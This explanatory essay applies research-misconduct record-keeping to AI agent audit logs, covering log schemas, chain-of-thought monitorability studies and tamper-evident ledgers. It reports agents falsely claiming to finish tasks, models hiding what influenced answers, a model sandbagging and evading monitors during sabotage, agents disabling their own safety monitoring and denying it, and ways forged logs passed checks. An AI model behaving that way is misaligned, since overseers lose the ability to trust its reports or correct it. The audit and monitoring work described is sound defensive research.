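The federal rule 42 CFR Part 93 covers misconduct in research funded by the Public Health Service. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised it in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). An institution or HHS must show that misconduct more likely than not occurred, and that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

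The revision changed what investigators may infer from missing records. Under the earlier wording, which FindLaw still displayed in January 2025, a lack of adequate records could be evidence of misconduct, as could destroying records or failing to provide them. The accuser still had to show fault, for example that the researcher could have kept the records but recklessly failed to.

The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, is narrower. Destroying records is evidence of misconduct if the researcher did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations. Refusing to provide records is also evidence if the researcher claims to have them. The provision no longer mentions records that are simply absent.

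Some of Imanishi-Kari's raw results were missing, probably because of a coffee spill. Under this provision, neither an accident like that nor deliberately deleting files before anyone had complained would count against a researcher. If the current rule had applied to Schön, it would not have covered any files he deleted before he knew of the allegations, although investigators could still have relied on the duplicated curves. One drawback is that a researcher who never keeps records may fare better under the rule than one who keeps them and later destroys them in a panic.

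The accused researcher, in turn, must prove any mitigating factors and any affirmative defense, meaning a reason not to hold them responsible even if the accusation is otherwise proved. But whoever decides the case must consider credible evidence of honest error when judging whether the accuser has proved misconduct. The rule therefore distinguishes disorganized records from concealment largely by what the researcher knew and when. The same approach would treat an AI agent's operator who deletes every log after 90 days differently from one who deletes a log after hearing about an incident.

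This makes it important to secure the evidence early. Whenever possible, institutions must collect the records before or when they tell the researcher about the allegation. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Research Records* (2025), which is not binding, recommends collecting raw data files with their metadata, such as when and how a file was made, not just screenshots. Institutions should document who has held the records since collection. Ideally, a reviewer can trace a published figure to its source data, because a mismatch may indicate falsification.

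### Millikan's 58 drops

Investigators can check a figure against its source data only if the researcher kept the data. To check a researcher's claim to have reported everything, they also need a record of the failures. The physicist Robert Millikan recorded many of his failures in his notebooks. He measured the charge of the electron by timing tiny oil drops as they fell and rose between electrically charged plates. His 1913 paper reported 58 drops and stated that these were "all of the drops experimented upon during 60 consecutive days", but his notebooks record many more.

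The historian Gerald Holton, writing in 1978, counted about 140 drops in two of Millikan's notebooks covering October 1911 to April 1912. Millikan had written "Error high will not use" next to one measurement. Holton thought Millikan was already convinced that electric charge comes in equal units and judged his data accordingly. Millikan was then in a dispute with Felix Ehrenhaft, who claimed to have found smaller charges.

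In 1981, Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian, counted 175 oil drops in Robert Millikan's notebooks. He treated the drops measured before February 13, 1912, the date of the earliest one Millikan published, as practice. Millikan had omitted 49 of the remaining 107. Some omissions had an evident reason, such as trouble with the apparatus or too few timings, but others did not. When Franklin added usable omitted drops to the calculation, the value for the electron's charge hardly changed but became slightly less precise.

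The physicist David Goodstein defended Millikan. He estimated that Millikan studied about 100 drops in the same period and abandoned about 25 of them partway through. Millikan published 58 of the remaining 75 or so. Goodstein also pointed out that elsewhere the paper described the 58 as drops with "complete series of observations", and that the sentence about "all of the drops" came in a discussion of air resistance, not of whether charge comes in units. Even on Goodstein's count, the paper omits about 17 apparently complete drops, so the sentence is hard to accept as written.

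The counts differ partly because Holton, Franklin and Goodstein chose different periods and different rules for what counted as a drop. Anyone who claims a record is complete should state the period it covers and the rule for what counts as an entry. For example, a company that reports on "all runs" of an agent should say whether that includes runs that crashed or were stopped early.

### What lets an outsider test a record

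In the Imanishi-Kari and Schön cases, some of the best evidence came from details that the researcher had not meant to record, such as the counter's numbers, the dents in the paper and the noise in the curves. A plain text log has few such details, since software can change an entry without leaving a mark. Other digital records have useful by-products, such as file metadata and the identification numbers that mail servers assign to messages. But a harness that summarizes each tool output may discard these by-products unless its designer chooses to keep them.

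These details are also hard to interpret without information about the equipment. The Secret Service could not tell which printer had produced a tape, partly because nobody had recorded when printers were swapped. The equivalent for an agent would be a record of which versions of the model, harness and tools it used, and when they changed.

Data held by somebody else can settle questions that the author's own records cannot. A logbook of who used the counters at MIT might have settled when Imanishi-Kari ran her tests, but MIT kept none. Schön controlled his raw files, so he could delete them. An agent's tools may record its actions separately, but an investigator can use those records only if somebody has arranged to preserve them and the agent's log contains enough detail to match its entries to them.

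Failures and exclusions also need to stay visible. In one experiment behind the *Cell* paper, Reis recorded only counts of 1,000 or more, which made it difficult to judge later whether 1,000 was a sensible threshold. Millikan's notebooks, by contrast, still show many of the drops he rejected. An agent's operator can run the same task twenty times, keep the log of the best attempt and delete the rest without leaving physical evidence such as a torn page. A reader may have no way to tell that the other nineteen runs took place unless a system that the operator cannot reset assigns each run a number as it starts.

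## Choosing what to record, including the agent's reasoning

Berry lost his patent claim to flat crystals because one measurement was missing. The designer of an agent's log can make the same mistake on a much larger scale, since a field the software doesn't record will be missing from every entry. The designer also has to choose the fields before anyone knows what a later dispute will be about.

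### Starting from the auditor's questions

*Auditable Agents*, published in April 2026, starts from the verdict an auditor has to reach and works back to the evidence. Its five dimensions correspond to five questions:

- Action recoverability: what did the agent do?
- Lifecycle coverage: which attempts, retries, approvals and handovers surrounded the action?
- Policy checkability: can the auditor determine whether the action complied with a rule?
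- Responsibility attribution: which person, agent or component was responsible?
- Evidence integrity: can the auditor trust that nobody has altered the record?

The paper's main example is a company agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. Suppose the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the content, and a person approved the second version. If the log contains only the database query and the email that was sent, the auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the block.

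A log can also include every action and still be nearly useless. If each entry shows that the agent called a database but omits the query and the result, the action coverage rate is 100%, because every action appears. However, record fidelity, the share of the necessary fields that are recorded, is close to zero.

Gaps between actions are harder to measure. A log that covers 90% of a run's phases may be missing one step or a thousand. A missing approval entry may mean that nobody asked for approval, or that somebody approved the action and the harness failed to record it. The paper suggests marking the start and end of each phase but leaves the problem open. For approvals, a designer can at least require an explicit value such as "not requested", so that a blank always means missing information.

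### How one missing field can defeat an audit

Suppose a company requires a person's approval before an agent emails anyone outside the company. To check this rule, an auditor needs each email's recipient and sending time, and the time of any approval. If the log doesn't record approvals, the auditor can't use it to tell whether the agent complied, no matter how many accurate entries it contains.

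*Auditable Agents* states this as a proposition. For a rule π, let F(π) be the set of fields an auditor needs to decide it, and let S(π) be the steps whose entries could supply those fields. Let R(s) be the fields that the log preserves about step s. The auditor can decide the rule only if

F(π) ⊆ ⋃ R(s), taking the union over all s in S(π).

If one needed field is missing from R(s) for every relevant step, the condition fails. The outcome is then "undecidable", which the paper writes as ⊥, rather than "comply" or "violate".

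The paper acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from what it means to need a field. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee that the auditor can reach an answer. If the log records an approval for one outside email but has no approval information about the other 39, the field exists, but the auditor can't judge those 39. Conversely, if every recipient was a colleague, the auditor could confirm compliance without any approval data. A designer should therefore test each rule on realistic cases as well as check that the fields exist.

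The proposition covers only rules that a program can check from fields. A rule against disclosing anything that might identify a customer requires judgment about the content of an email. Keeping the full text in the log can help, but no single field shows whether the email broke the rule.

### Measurements from existing tools

*Auditable Agents* supports its argument with three sets of measurements, all made with its authors' own tools. One set comes from a scanner that searched the code of six open-source agent projects, including SWE-agent, and produced 617 security findings, 269 of which it rated critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from a model without checking it.

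These weaknesses are only indirect evidence about logging, because a project with insecure tools could still keep a good log. The raw count may also be inflated, since a later version of the scanner produced 680 findings for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and then automatically classified 615 of them as likely false alarms.

The second tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the call's arguments, output, time and policy decision. Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so delay is a poor reason to leave tool calls out of a log. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated test set and had a false positive rate of 1.2% on 500 harmless calls. It is weaker at establishing responsibility because it identifies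 the component that made a call but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

The third tool addresses missing logs. It slightly alters how models choose their words, leaving a statistical pattern that an auditor with the right key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens, or word-sized fragments, to the right agent. When the agents' identifiers were all removed, its attribution score was between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. But the pattern is added as the agents write, so an operator has to set the tool up in advance. It also can't show whether an action complied with a rule or restore a field that nobody recorded.

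The paper does not audit any single system on all five dimensions, and it examines no commercial products. It also does not establish how high a system should score on each measure.

### A full entry for one tool call

*Agent Flight Recorder* proposes eight fields for each action. Suppose the bookkeeper in the invoice example works for an outside firm, so the email needs approval. The entry might look like this:

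| Field | What it should hold | The invoice email |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Send the bookkeeper an email giving $18,240 as the March total |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that applied, their version and the verdict | Outside-email rule, version 4: refer to a person |
| Human approval | Who approved the action, what they saw and when | Office manager, shown only the draft email, 10:02:40 |
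| Execution | The exact command that ran | The same email with a confidentiality notice added |
| Effects | The observable result | Accepted by the mail server, with a message number |
| Context provenance | The sources and earlier outputs the agent used, and whether this was a test or live system | Fingerprint of the script's output, including the error for the twelfth file; live system |
| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the agent program, tools and add-ons | The harness and mail tool in use that day |
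| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, and with what authority | None; the request came from a person |

Intent and execution are separate because software can change a command on its way to the tool. In this case the mail tool added a harmless notice, but a tool might expand a short instruction into a command that deletes files.

The approval field needs to include what the approver saw. The office manager approved this email without knowing that one invoice had failed to open, so the approval is not evidence that the total was right. *Agent Flight Recorder* also recommends a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action, because otherwise anyone who can write to the log could type in an approver's name.

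Context provenance relies partly on fingerprints, which let an auditor check whether a document is the one the agent used but not reconstruct it. If the agent read a web page that has since changed, the auditor will need a saved copy. The operator should therefore keep the full input the model received, including its standing instructions. In long runs, the harness may drop or condense earlier messages to make room, so the model's input may differ from the conversation the user remembers.

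The schema's code field doesn't include the model. A designer should add the model's version and settings, because a provider can update a hosted model while the operator's code stays the same.

An action that never ran still needs an entry. If the rule had blocked the email, the entry would contain the proposed message and the verdict, with the execution field marked "did not run". A second attempt should get its own entry and refer to the first, so that an auditor can see whether the agent fixed the problem or only reworded the message. The log should also include replies the harness rejects before they become tool calls, such as those SWE-agent discarded. If a call times out, it may or may not have taken effect, and the entry should record that uncertainty. Otherwise, a retry could send the email a second time while the log shows one failure and one success.

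### The case for and against keeping reasoning text

The intent field holds the action the model proposed but not the reasoning behind it. *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately leaves out reasoning text because its format varies between providers and model versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers from logging it.

The contractual objection is decisive where it applies, but the others seem weaker. A log can store reasoning as free text labelled with the model's version, so models need not all write in the same way. Emails and database results also raise privacy problems, which the Flight Recorder handles by encrypting each event's contents and letting the operator disclose events one at a time. It could treat reasoning text the same way.

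Google's published approach to agent security includes logging intermediate reasoning steps where feasible, along with inputs, tool calls and outputs. Reasoning text may show how an agent divided up its task, which plans it considered and dropped, or why it relied on one document rather than another. A log of tool calls includes none of this unless the agent acted on it, so an auditor may not be able to tell what an action was for, as in Singh's case.

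The choice isn't simply between keeping reasoning text and leaving it out, because an operator may receive it in different forms.

| Form | What the operator can log | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | The text as the model produced it | Read it, search it and run an automated monitor on it |
| Summarized | A shorter version supplied by the provider | Follow the main points, without knowing what the summary omits |
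| Encrypted | Data that only the provider can decode | Preserve it and ask the provider to decode it |
| Absent | Nothing | Rely on actions, outputs and context |

Encrypted reasoning may be worth keeping even though the operator can't read it. After a serious incident, the provider could decrypt the stored copy, and the operator could show that it came from the run in question. The auditor would still depend on the provider's cooperation.

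The leading companies have mostly not released their models' raw reasoning. When OpenAI researchers compared models in late 2025 for *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), they had to leave out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models because the APIs returned only summaries of the reasoning. They could test the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek R1, which provided their full reasoning.

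*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains that developers are reluctant to share raw reasoning because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Some outsiders have had access under special agreements. Several developers shared raw reasoning with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, for a risk assessment in early 2026, and Google DeepMind has said it may do so when an evaluation needs it. An ordinary business gets no such access, but it can run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and keep the raw reasoning.

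Raw text can also be hard to read. Davies and Bearman cite an OpenAI incident report that printed extracts from agents' reasoning beside "plain-language interpretations", presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. Since such interpretations are written later and by a different author, a log should keep the original wording and store any interpretation as a separate, dated entry.

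### What a monitor can learn from reasoning text

Davies and Bearman describe three ways readable reasoning text can mislead. A model may settle on an answer first and write a justification afterwards. It may need the extra computation from writing the text, although the words don't reflect that computation. Or the wording may carry a hidden code. No single test detects all three. Researchers can plant a hint and check whether the text mentions it, alter the text and see whether the answer changes, or paraphrase the text and see whether the model performs worse.

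Guan and colleagues study a more practical question: can someone who sees a model's output predict a particular fact about its behavior? They call this monitorability, and it depends on the reader as well as the model. Accurate reasoning in French, for example, is no use to a monitor that can't understand French. The usual monitor in their experiments was another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, and they used three kinds of test:

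- In intervention tests, researchers change one part of the input, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case. The monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to the solution. When the model answers correctly, the monitor looks for signs of one of those routes.
- Outcome tests use tasks where researchers can establish misbehavior without reading the reasoning. If a program passes tests that no honest solution could pass, for instance, the model must have cheated.

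The score is the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. A monitor that flags everything catches all misbehavior but scores zero, because it never clears a harmless case. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless cases scores 0.98. Unlike some common measures, the score doesn't change just because one model misbehaves more often than another.

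Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell whether a hint caused any particular answer. Suppose a model guesses among four options and picks D 25% of the time. After researchers add a hint that D is correct, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses the rest of the time. It now picks D in 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 85% of cases, an increase of 60 percentage points, so the hint must account for at least 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or about 71%, of the D answers. The true share is 94%, but the researchers can't know that from the answers alone, so they give a monitor full marks for sensitivity if it detects the hint's influence in at least 71% of the D answers.

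Monitors that saw only the reasoning text did much better than monitors that saw only tool calls, tool outputs and final answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports this advantage in almost every setting across 24 test environments. Monitors with access to everything generally did best, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

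However, monitors did very poorly at detecting when a model had changed its judgment of a personal dispute to please the user. In another set of tasks, the researchers gave agents broken tools or withheld essential information. Some agents falsely claimed to have finished, and in some of these cases the monitor found no sign of the lie in their reasoning. Guan and colleagues suggest that such a simple lie may require no written reasoning. All their monitors were OpenAI models, which may have had an advantage in reading the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

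### Influences that reasoning text leaves out

Agents get much of their information from tools, and their reasoning text is less reliable about that information. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions people disagree about, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and gave them a clue to the user's views. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and it either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history.

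One AI judge read only the final answer and decided whether it took the user's side. A separate judge read only the reasoning and looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer. Merely mentioning the user's views did not count. The researchers then calculated how often a model adopted the preference silently:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning acknowledges it)

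For example, if half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning acknowledges this in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers follow the preference without acknowledging it.

All 15 models acknowledged their decision less often when the clue came from a tool, even though the clue's wording was identical. The difference was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. All the models also acknowledged their decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

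Instructions did not reliably remove the difference between user messages and tool outputs. Asking models to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference in seven of the 15 models. In the Qwen 3.5 models, it narrowed mostly because they disclosed clues in the user's message less often. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points.

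Gema and colleagues also tested two monitors on the largest model from each family. Adding reasoning text to the rest of the transcript helped GPT-4o-mini detect the influence of both kinds of clue. It detectably helped the newer GPT-5.6 Luna only when the clue was in the user's message.

The study measures whether models state a decision, but it can't prove that the clue caused each answer. Between 43% and 58% of the answers took the user's side, depending on the condition, and some might have done so without the clue. To reduce this problem, the researchers counted only cases in which the same model had not committed itself when it saw no clue. A second AI judge found more acknowledgments in every model but the same overall pattern.

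For an auditor, this makes the record of what the model saw more important than the record of its reasoning. If an email in a tool's output influenced an agent's recommendation but the reasoning text doesn't mention it, only the context record will show that the email was there.

### Less informative reasoning in newer models

The favorable results from 2025 may not hold for newer models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better at controlling its reasoning text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths, even for monitors that could see everything. Astra can also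 complete many more tasks without any reasoning text.

In some tests, OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. Astra was able to underperform deliberately without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden codes in Astra's reasoning.

OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well behave better, but a monitor that relies on its reasoning could also raise fewer flags if that reasoning reveals less. In a later update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned readers to weigh the absence of observed failures against the limits of its monitoring.

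Other developers report smaller changes. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but describes its reasoning as legible and informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning text than an earlier version. Davies and Bearman warn that the companies' figures are hard to compare, because the companies use different tests, and hard for outsiders to reproduce. Penalizing a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning can also reduce monitorability.

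Reasoning text is therefore more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. In one test, a model that had an incentive to hide its knowledge wrote in its reasoning that it would deliberately choose a wrong answer. An auditor who finds such a statement has good reason to investigate. Finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that the agent behaved well, especially if the reasoning is short or the log contains only a summary. The log should record which form of reasoning text it holds and, for the many models with a setting for it, how much reasoning the operator asked for.

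### Questions asked after the run

An auditor can also question the model about what it did. OpenAI tested this by asking follow-up questions, such as whether the model had made meaningful use of a hint. The model still had access to the original request, its reasoning and its answer. The questions generally improved monitorability, especially when the model had done little reasoning the first time.

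Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning text; monitors improved less when they saw only the model's reply to the follow-up question. The agents in the planted-file tests also disclosed less in their final reports than during the work. Reasoning text is usually a better source for finding out what went wrong than what the agent tells the user.

An auditor who questions the agent after a run should log the answers as new entries with their own dates, and record which model answered and what material it had. If the provider has replaced the model, or nobody kept the original reasoning, the answers come from a system that lacks information available during the run.

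### What laws and standards require

Laws on AI logging give designers little help with these choices. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the systems after they go on the market and oversee their operation. The article applies to an agent only if it counts as high-risk, for example because an employer uses it to screen job applicants.

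Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not mention reasoning text.

An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from August 2, 2028 to those in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

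Technical standards may eventually be more specific. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a project on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. *Agent Flight Recorder* also mentions a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, that defines a tamper-evident audit format for agents. The draft is only a proposal, so nobody has to follow it.

A company could probably satisfy Article 12 with a log that has no approval field and still be unable to show whether its agent followed the company's own rule about outside emails.

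## Choosing who writes the log so that omissions show

A log can omit an event even if its format has a field for everything an auditor needs. In most agent systems, the harness writes every entry, so the auditor has nothing to compare the log with.

The agent's own report can't serve as the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that the average report referred to only 9.4% of the actions. Much of this omission is ordinary summarizing, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But reports left out more in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

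### A valid seal on a false log

Dai and colleagues audited 16 open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none that keeps a log an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it, and in the one case where the log has a checksum, the framework computes that too. The other thirteen keep no such log. A language model read the source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that passed. The audit leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

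The easiest protection to add is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added one to aider, a coding assistant, and then modified aider to write a false log while it was running. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a made-up passage in which the model reported rerunning all the tests successfully. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs because aider had computed it over the false entries. Zhao proves more generally that sealing the submitted entries cannot show that every entry was submitted.

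Omissions also happen unintentionally, as in the 19 runs where the unmodified SWE-agent discarded some of the model's tool calls. Across all 28 of its runs with GPT-5.5, the logs lack 37 of the 412 calls the model made.

The problem also varies with the model. The researchers found misleading SWE-agent logs in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. An operator who has tested a harness with one model can't assume its logs will be as complete with another.

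### What readers notice without a second account

Dai and colleagues also tested whether a careful reader could still spot a false log. Five harnesses, all using Claude Sonnet 5, attempted each of 14 coding tasks twice, for a total of 140 runs. Eight tasks recreated failures from real systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. Three AI models then read the logs, along with two items that the researchers had produced themselves: the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code.

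The readers correctly named the software fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. A majority of five human readers named it in 11 of 14 runs.

The AI readers were much worse at judging their own evidence. Each had to quote the passages it relied on and label those that rested on something other than the agent's own words. A mechanical rule then located each passage and identified who had written it. Claude Sonnet 5 labeled 87% of its passages as having such support, but the figure under the rule was 69%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the two figures were 96% and 41%, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro they were 94% and 48%. Even the lower figures are generous, because the rule counted tool outputs that the harness had filed. Only 16% to 22% of the passages came from outside the harness, all from the two items the researchers had supplied.

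The researchers next altered 115 logs by removing, changing or adding one item in each. They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably tell the altered copy from the original when it saw both. Each reader then judged one copy at a time.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
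| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five genuine logs. Claude flagged 5% of genuine logs, and even that rate would be a problem in practice. If one log in a hundred were altered, about ten of every eleven logs Claude flagged would be genuine.

Readers had particular trouble with omissions. When asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected more faithful logs than incomplete ones. Claude did better with the invented passage, objecting to it in all 14 logs. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the same passage as the agent's own report all 14 times. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should ask it directly whether the log is faithful, and even then shouldn't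 expect it to find omissions.

### A second writer at two boundaries

Any harness has to send requests to a model, and it has to act on a computer. Dai and colleagues placed recorders at both points. This second writer is outside the harness's control and keeps its own account, which they call a ledger. The method has four steps:

1. A proxy between the harness and the model saves every request and reply. The harness normally sends each tool output to the model in its next request, so the proxy captures most tool outputs as well.
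2. A monitor on the computer records every process that starts and every file that changes. It also records each process's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program finished successfully.
3. Both recorders write to an append-only ledger with its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest row. Another small program copies the harness's log while the harness is writing it, so any later edit to the log will show.
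4. After the run, a program compares the two accounts in both directions. The omission check looks for material that is in the ledger but missing from the log. The reverse check looks for material that is in the log but missing from the ledger, which means that the harness invented or changed it.

Suppose the harness had left the error for the twelfth file out of its log in the invoice run. The model received that error in the next request, so the ledger would contain it and the omission check would report the gap. If the harness had added an entry stating that all twelve files opened, the reverse check would find nothing in the ledger to match it.

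Harnesses also write some harmless text that never reaches the model, such as a notice that the last action did not run. The researchers exempt this text based only on its position in the log. They dropped a draft exemption that matched particular phrases because an adversary could include those phrases in a false entry. The core software is about 230 lines long, and each log format needs another 15 to 26 lines.

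It matters that a program, rather than an AI reader, makes the comparison. When the researchers gave the AI readers the ledger along with the log, the readers' success rate at naming the fault changed by at most two percentage points in the Claude Sonnet 5 runs. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Claude's success rate as a reader fell by six points.

### Alterations found and false alarms

The researchers tested the two checks under increasingly realistic conditions.

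| Runs and conditions | Alterations found | Unaltered logs flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5; original log available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Could not be measured |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro; one unfamiliar log at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 with the exemptions named in advance, 1 with all exemptions |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses; all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses; same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

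In the DeepSeek runs, the checks found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 changes and 38 of 43 inventions. They also raised 37 false alarms, most of them because the harness logs the last tool output of a run but never sends it to the model. The researchers had exempted this for one harness in advance, and extended the exemption to two more after reading the logs. This and other additions reduced the false alarms to four, and a revised rule for aider reduced them to one. The resulting figure of 1 in 115 is probably too favorable, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after seeing the logs.

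The researchers dealt with this problem in the GPT-5.5 runs by committing every rule before the first run. The reverse check then flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The omission check reported missing material in 15 of them, which SWE-agent had in fact omitted. The rules were still strict enough to catch mismatched logs, since the reverse check flagged all 199 unaltered logs that the researchers compared with ledgers from different tasks.

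The figure of 52 of 56 includes a correction for one harness, opencode, which uses a database as its log. The scoring program chosen in advance couldn't read that database properly and recognized only three of eight omissions. After the researchers decoded the database, the same check found all eight.

The researchers also tried to defeat the system. They gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one false passage to each of 100 logs. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine passage from the log and succeeded, because the reverse check tested only whether a passage appeared in the ledger, not how many times. An agent's true statement that the tests had passed could therefore be repeated after a later change broke them. A stricter check that limits such reuse caught all 50 attempts in a second round, even though the model had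 been told the new rule. However, it also flagged 2 of 21 genuine logs from a harness called cline.

The method has fairly low overhead. The ledger needs about 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checks. The researchers' implementation used 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the system kept every version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

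### False results that reach both accounts

A second account is less useful if the harness puts the same falsehood into both. To test this, Dai and colleagues modified a harness to change failed test results to passes before the model or the log received them. The proxy saved the false results too, so comparing the text of the two accounts would have found nothing wrong. The recorded exit codes exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs where a test had failed, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

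The agent fixed the software in 12 of the 14 modified runs anyway. In the other two, Claude concluded from the log alone that the fault remained, but after also seeing the ledger, it said the agent had fixed it. Claude may have mistaken a second copy of the false result for independent support.

An exit code contains very little information. If the invoice script printed an error for one file and otherwise finished normally, its exit code might still indicate success. The last tool output of a run never returns to the model, so the checks can compare it only with the exit code in the ledger. The checks missed an alteration that changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in such an output. They also ignore prompts that the harness writes itself.

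The experiments were simpler than many real deployments. They used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and in the GPT-5.5 runs the harness's only network connection was through the proxy. An agent that sends email or updates a customer database needs other connections, and the second writer has to cover those too.

The agent and harness must also be unable to switch off the second writer. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents running on OpenAI's models weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during their tasks, and that one denied doing so. OpenAI had also seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off in several cases, which The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes as exposing a gap in oversight.

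*Agent Flight Recorder* suggests remote attestation as a partial remedy. The recorder would run in a protected part of the processor, which would sign a statement identifying the exact software running there. An outsider could check that statement against the published version of the software. This would make it harder to bypass the recorder unnoticed, but somebody might still steal the signing key or find a route that doesn't pass through the recorder.

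### Numbering entries so that gaps show

Numbered entries can expose gaps in an agent's log, much as page numbers do in a laboratory notebook. But *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), an article about an open-source logging tool, explains that someone who holds the only copy of a hash-chained log can delete a day's entries and rebuild the chain. Zorz's solution is for an outside party to regularly store the entry count and the latest hash, which will no longer match the log after the deletion.

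This catches deletions made after the outside party last stored the count, but it can't reveal an event that never received an entry. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating harm caused by groups of agents, tries to address this by numbering entries closer to the events. It places recorders at five points: calls to a model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and task handoffs between agents. Each recorder numbers the entries in its own channel, so if a channel contains entries 41 and 43 but not 42, an investigator knows that something is missing.

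The recorder has to assign each entry's number when the event occurs. If SWE-agent numbered its own entries after discarding a reply, the sequence would have no gap. Recording a tool call before letting it run also helps, because if the run then crashes, the log still has an entry for the call, though without a result. Someone could still remove the last few entries of a run without leaving a visible gap, because no later entry would follow them. A final entry stating the total number of entries would help, as long as an outside party has a copy of it.

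*Agent Flight Recorder* has a similar weakness. It groups events into batches that each refer to the previous one, so a reader can detect a missing batch but not an event missing from inside a batch.

The numbers also don't account for actions that bypass the capture points. Sardianos and colleagues therefore propose that the operator publish a signed statement before the system starts, listing the channels it records and the ones it knows it doesn't. An investigator could then distinguish evidence that nobody arranged to collect from evidence that has disappeared. For the invoice agent, the statement might say that the operator records every use of the mail tool but not the network connections that scripts open. An auditor would then know that scripts may have sent messages that don't appear in the list of tool calls, even if that list is complete.

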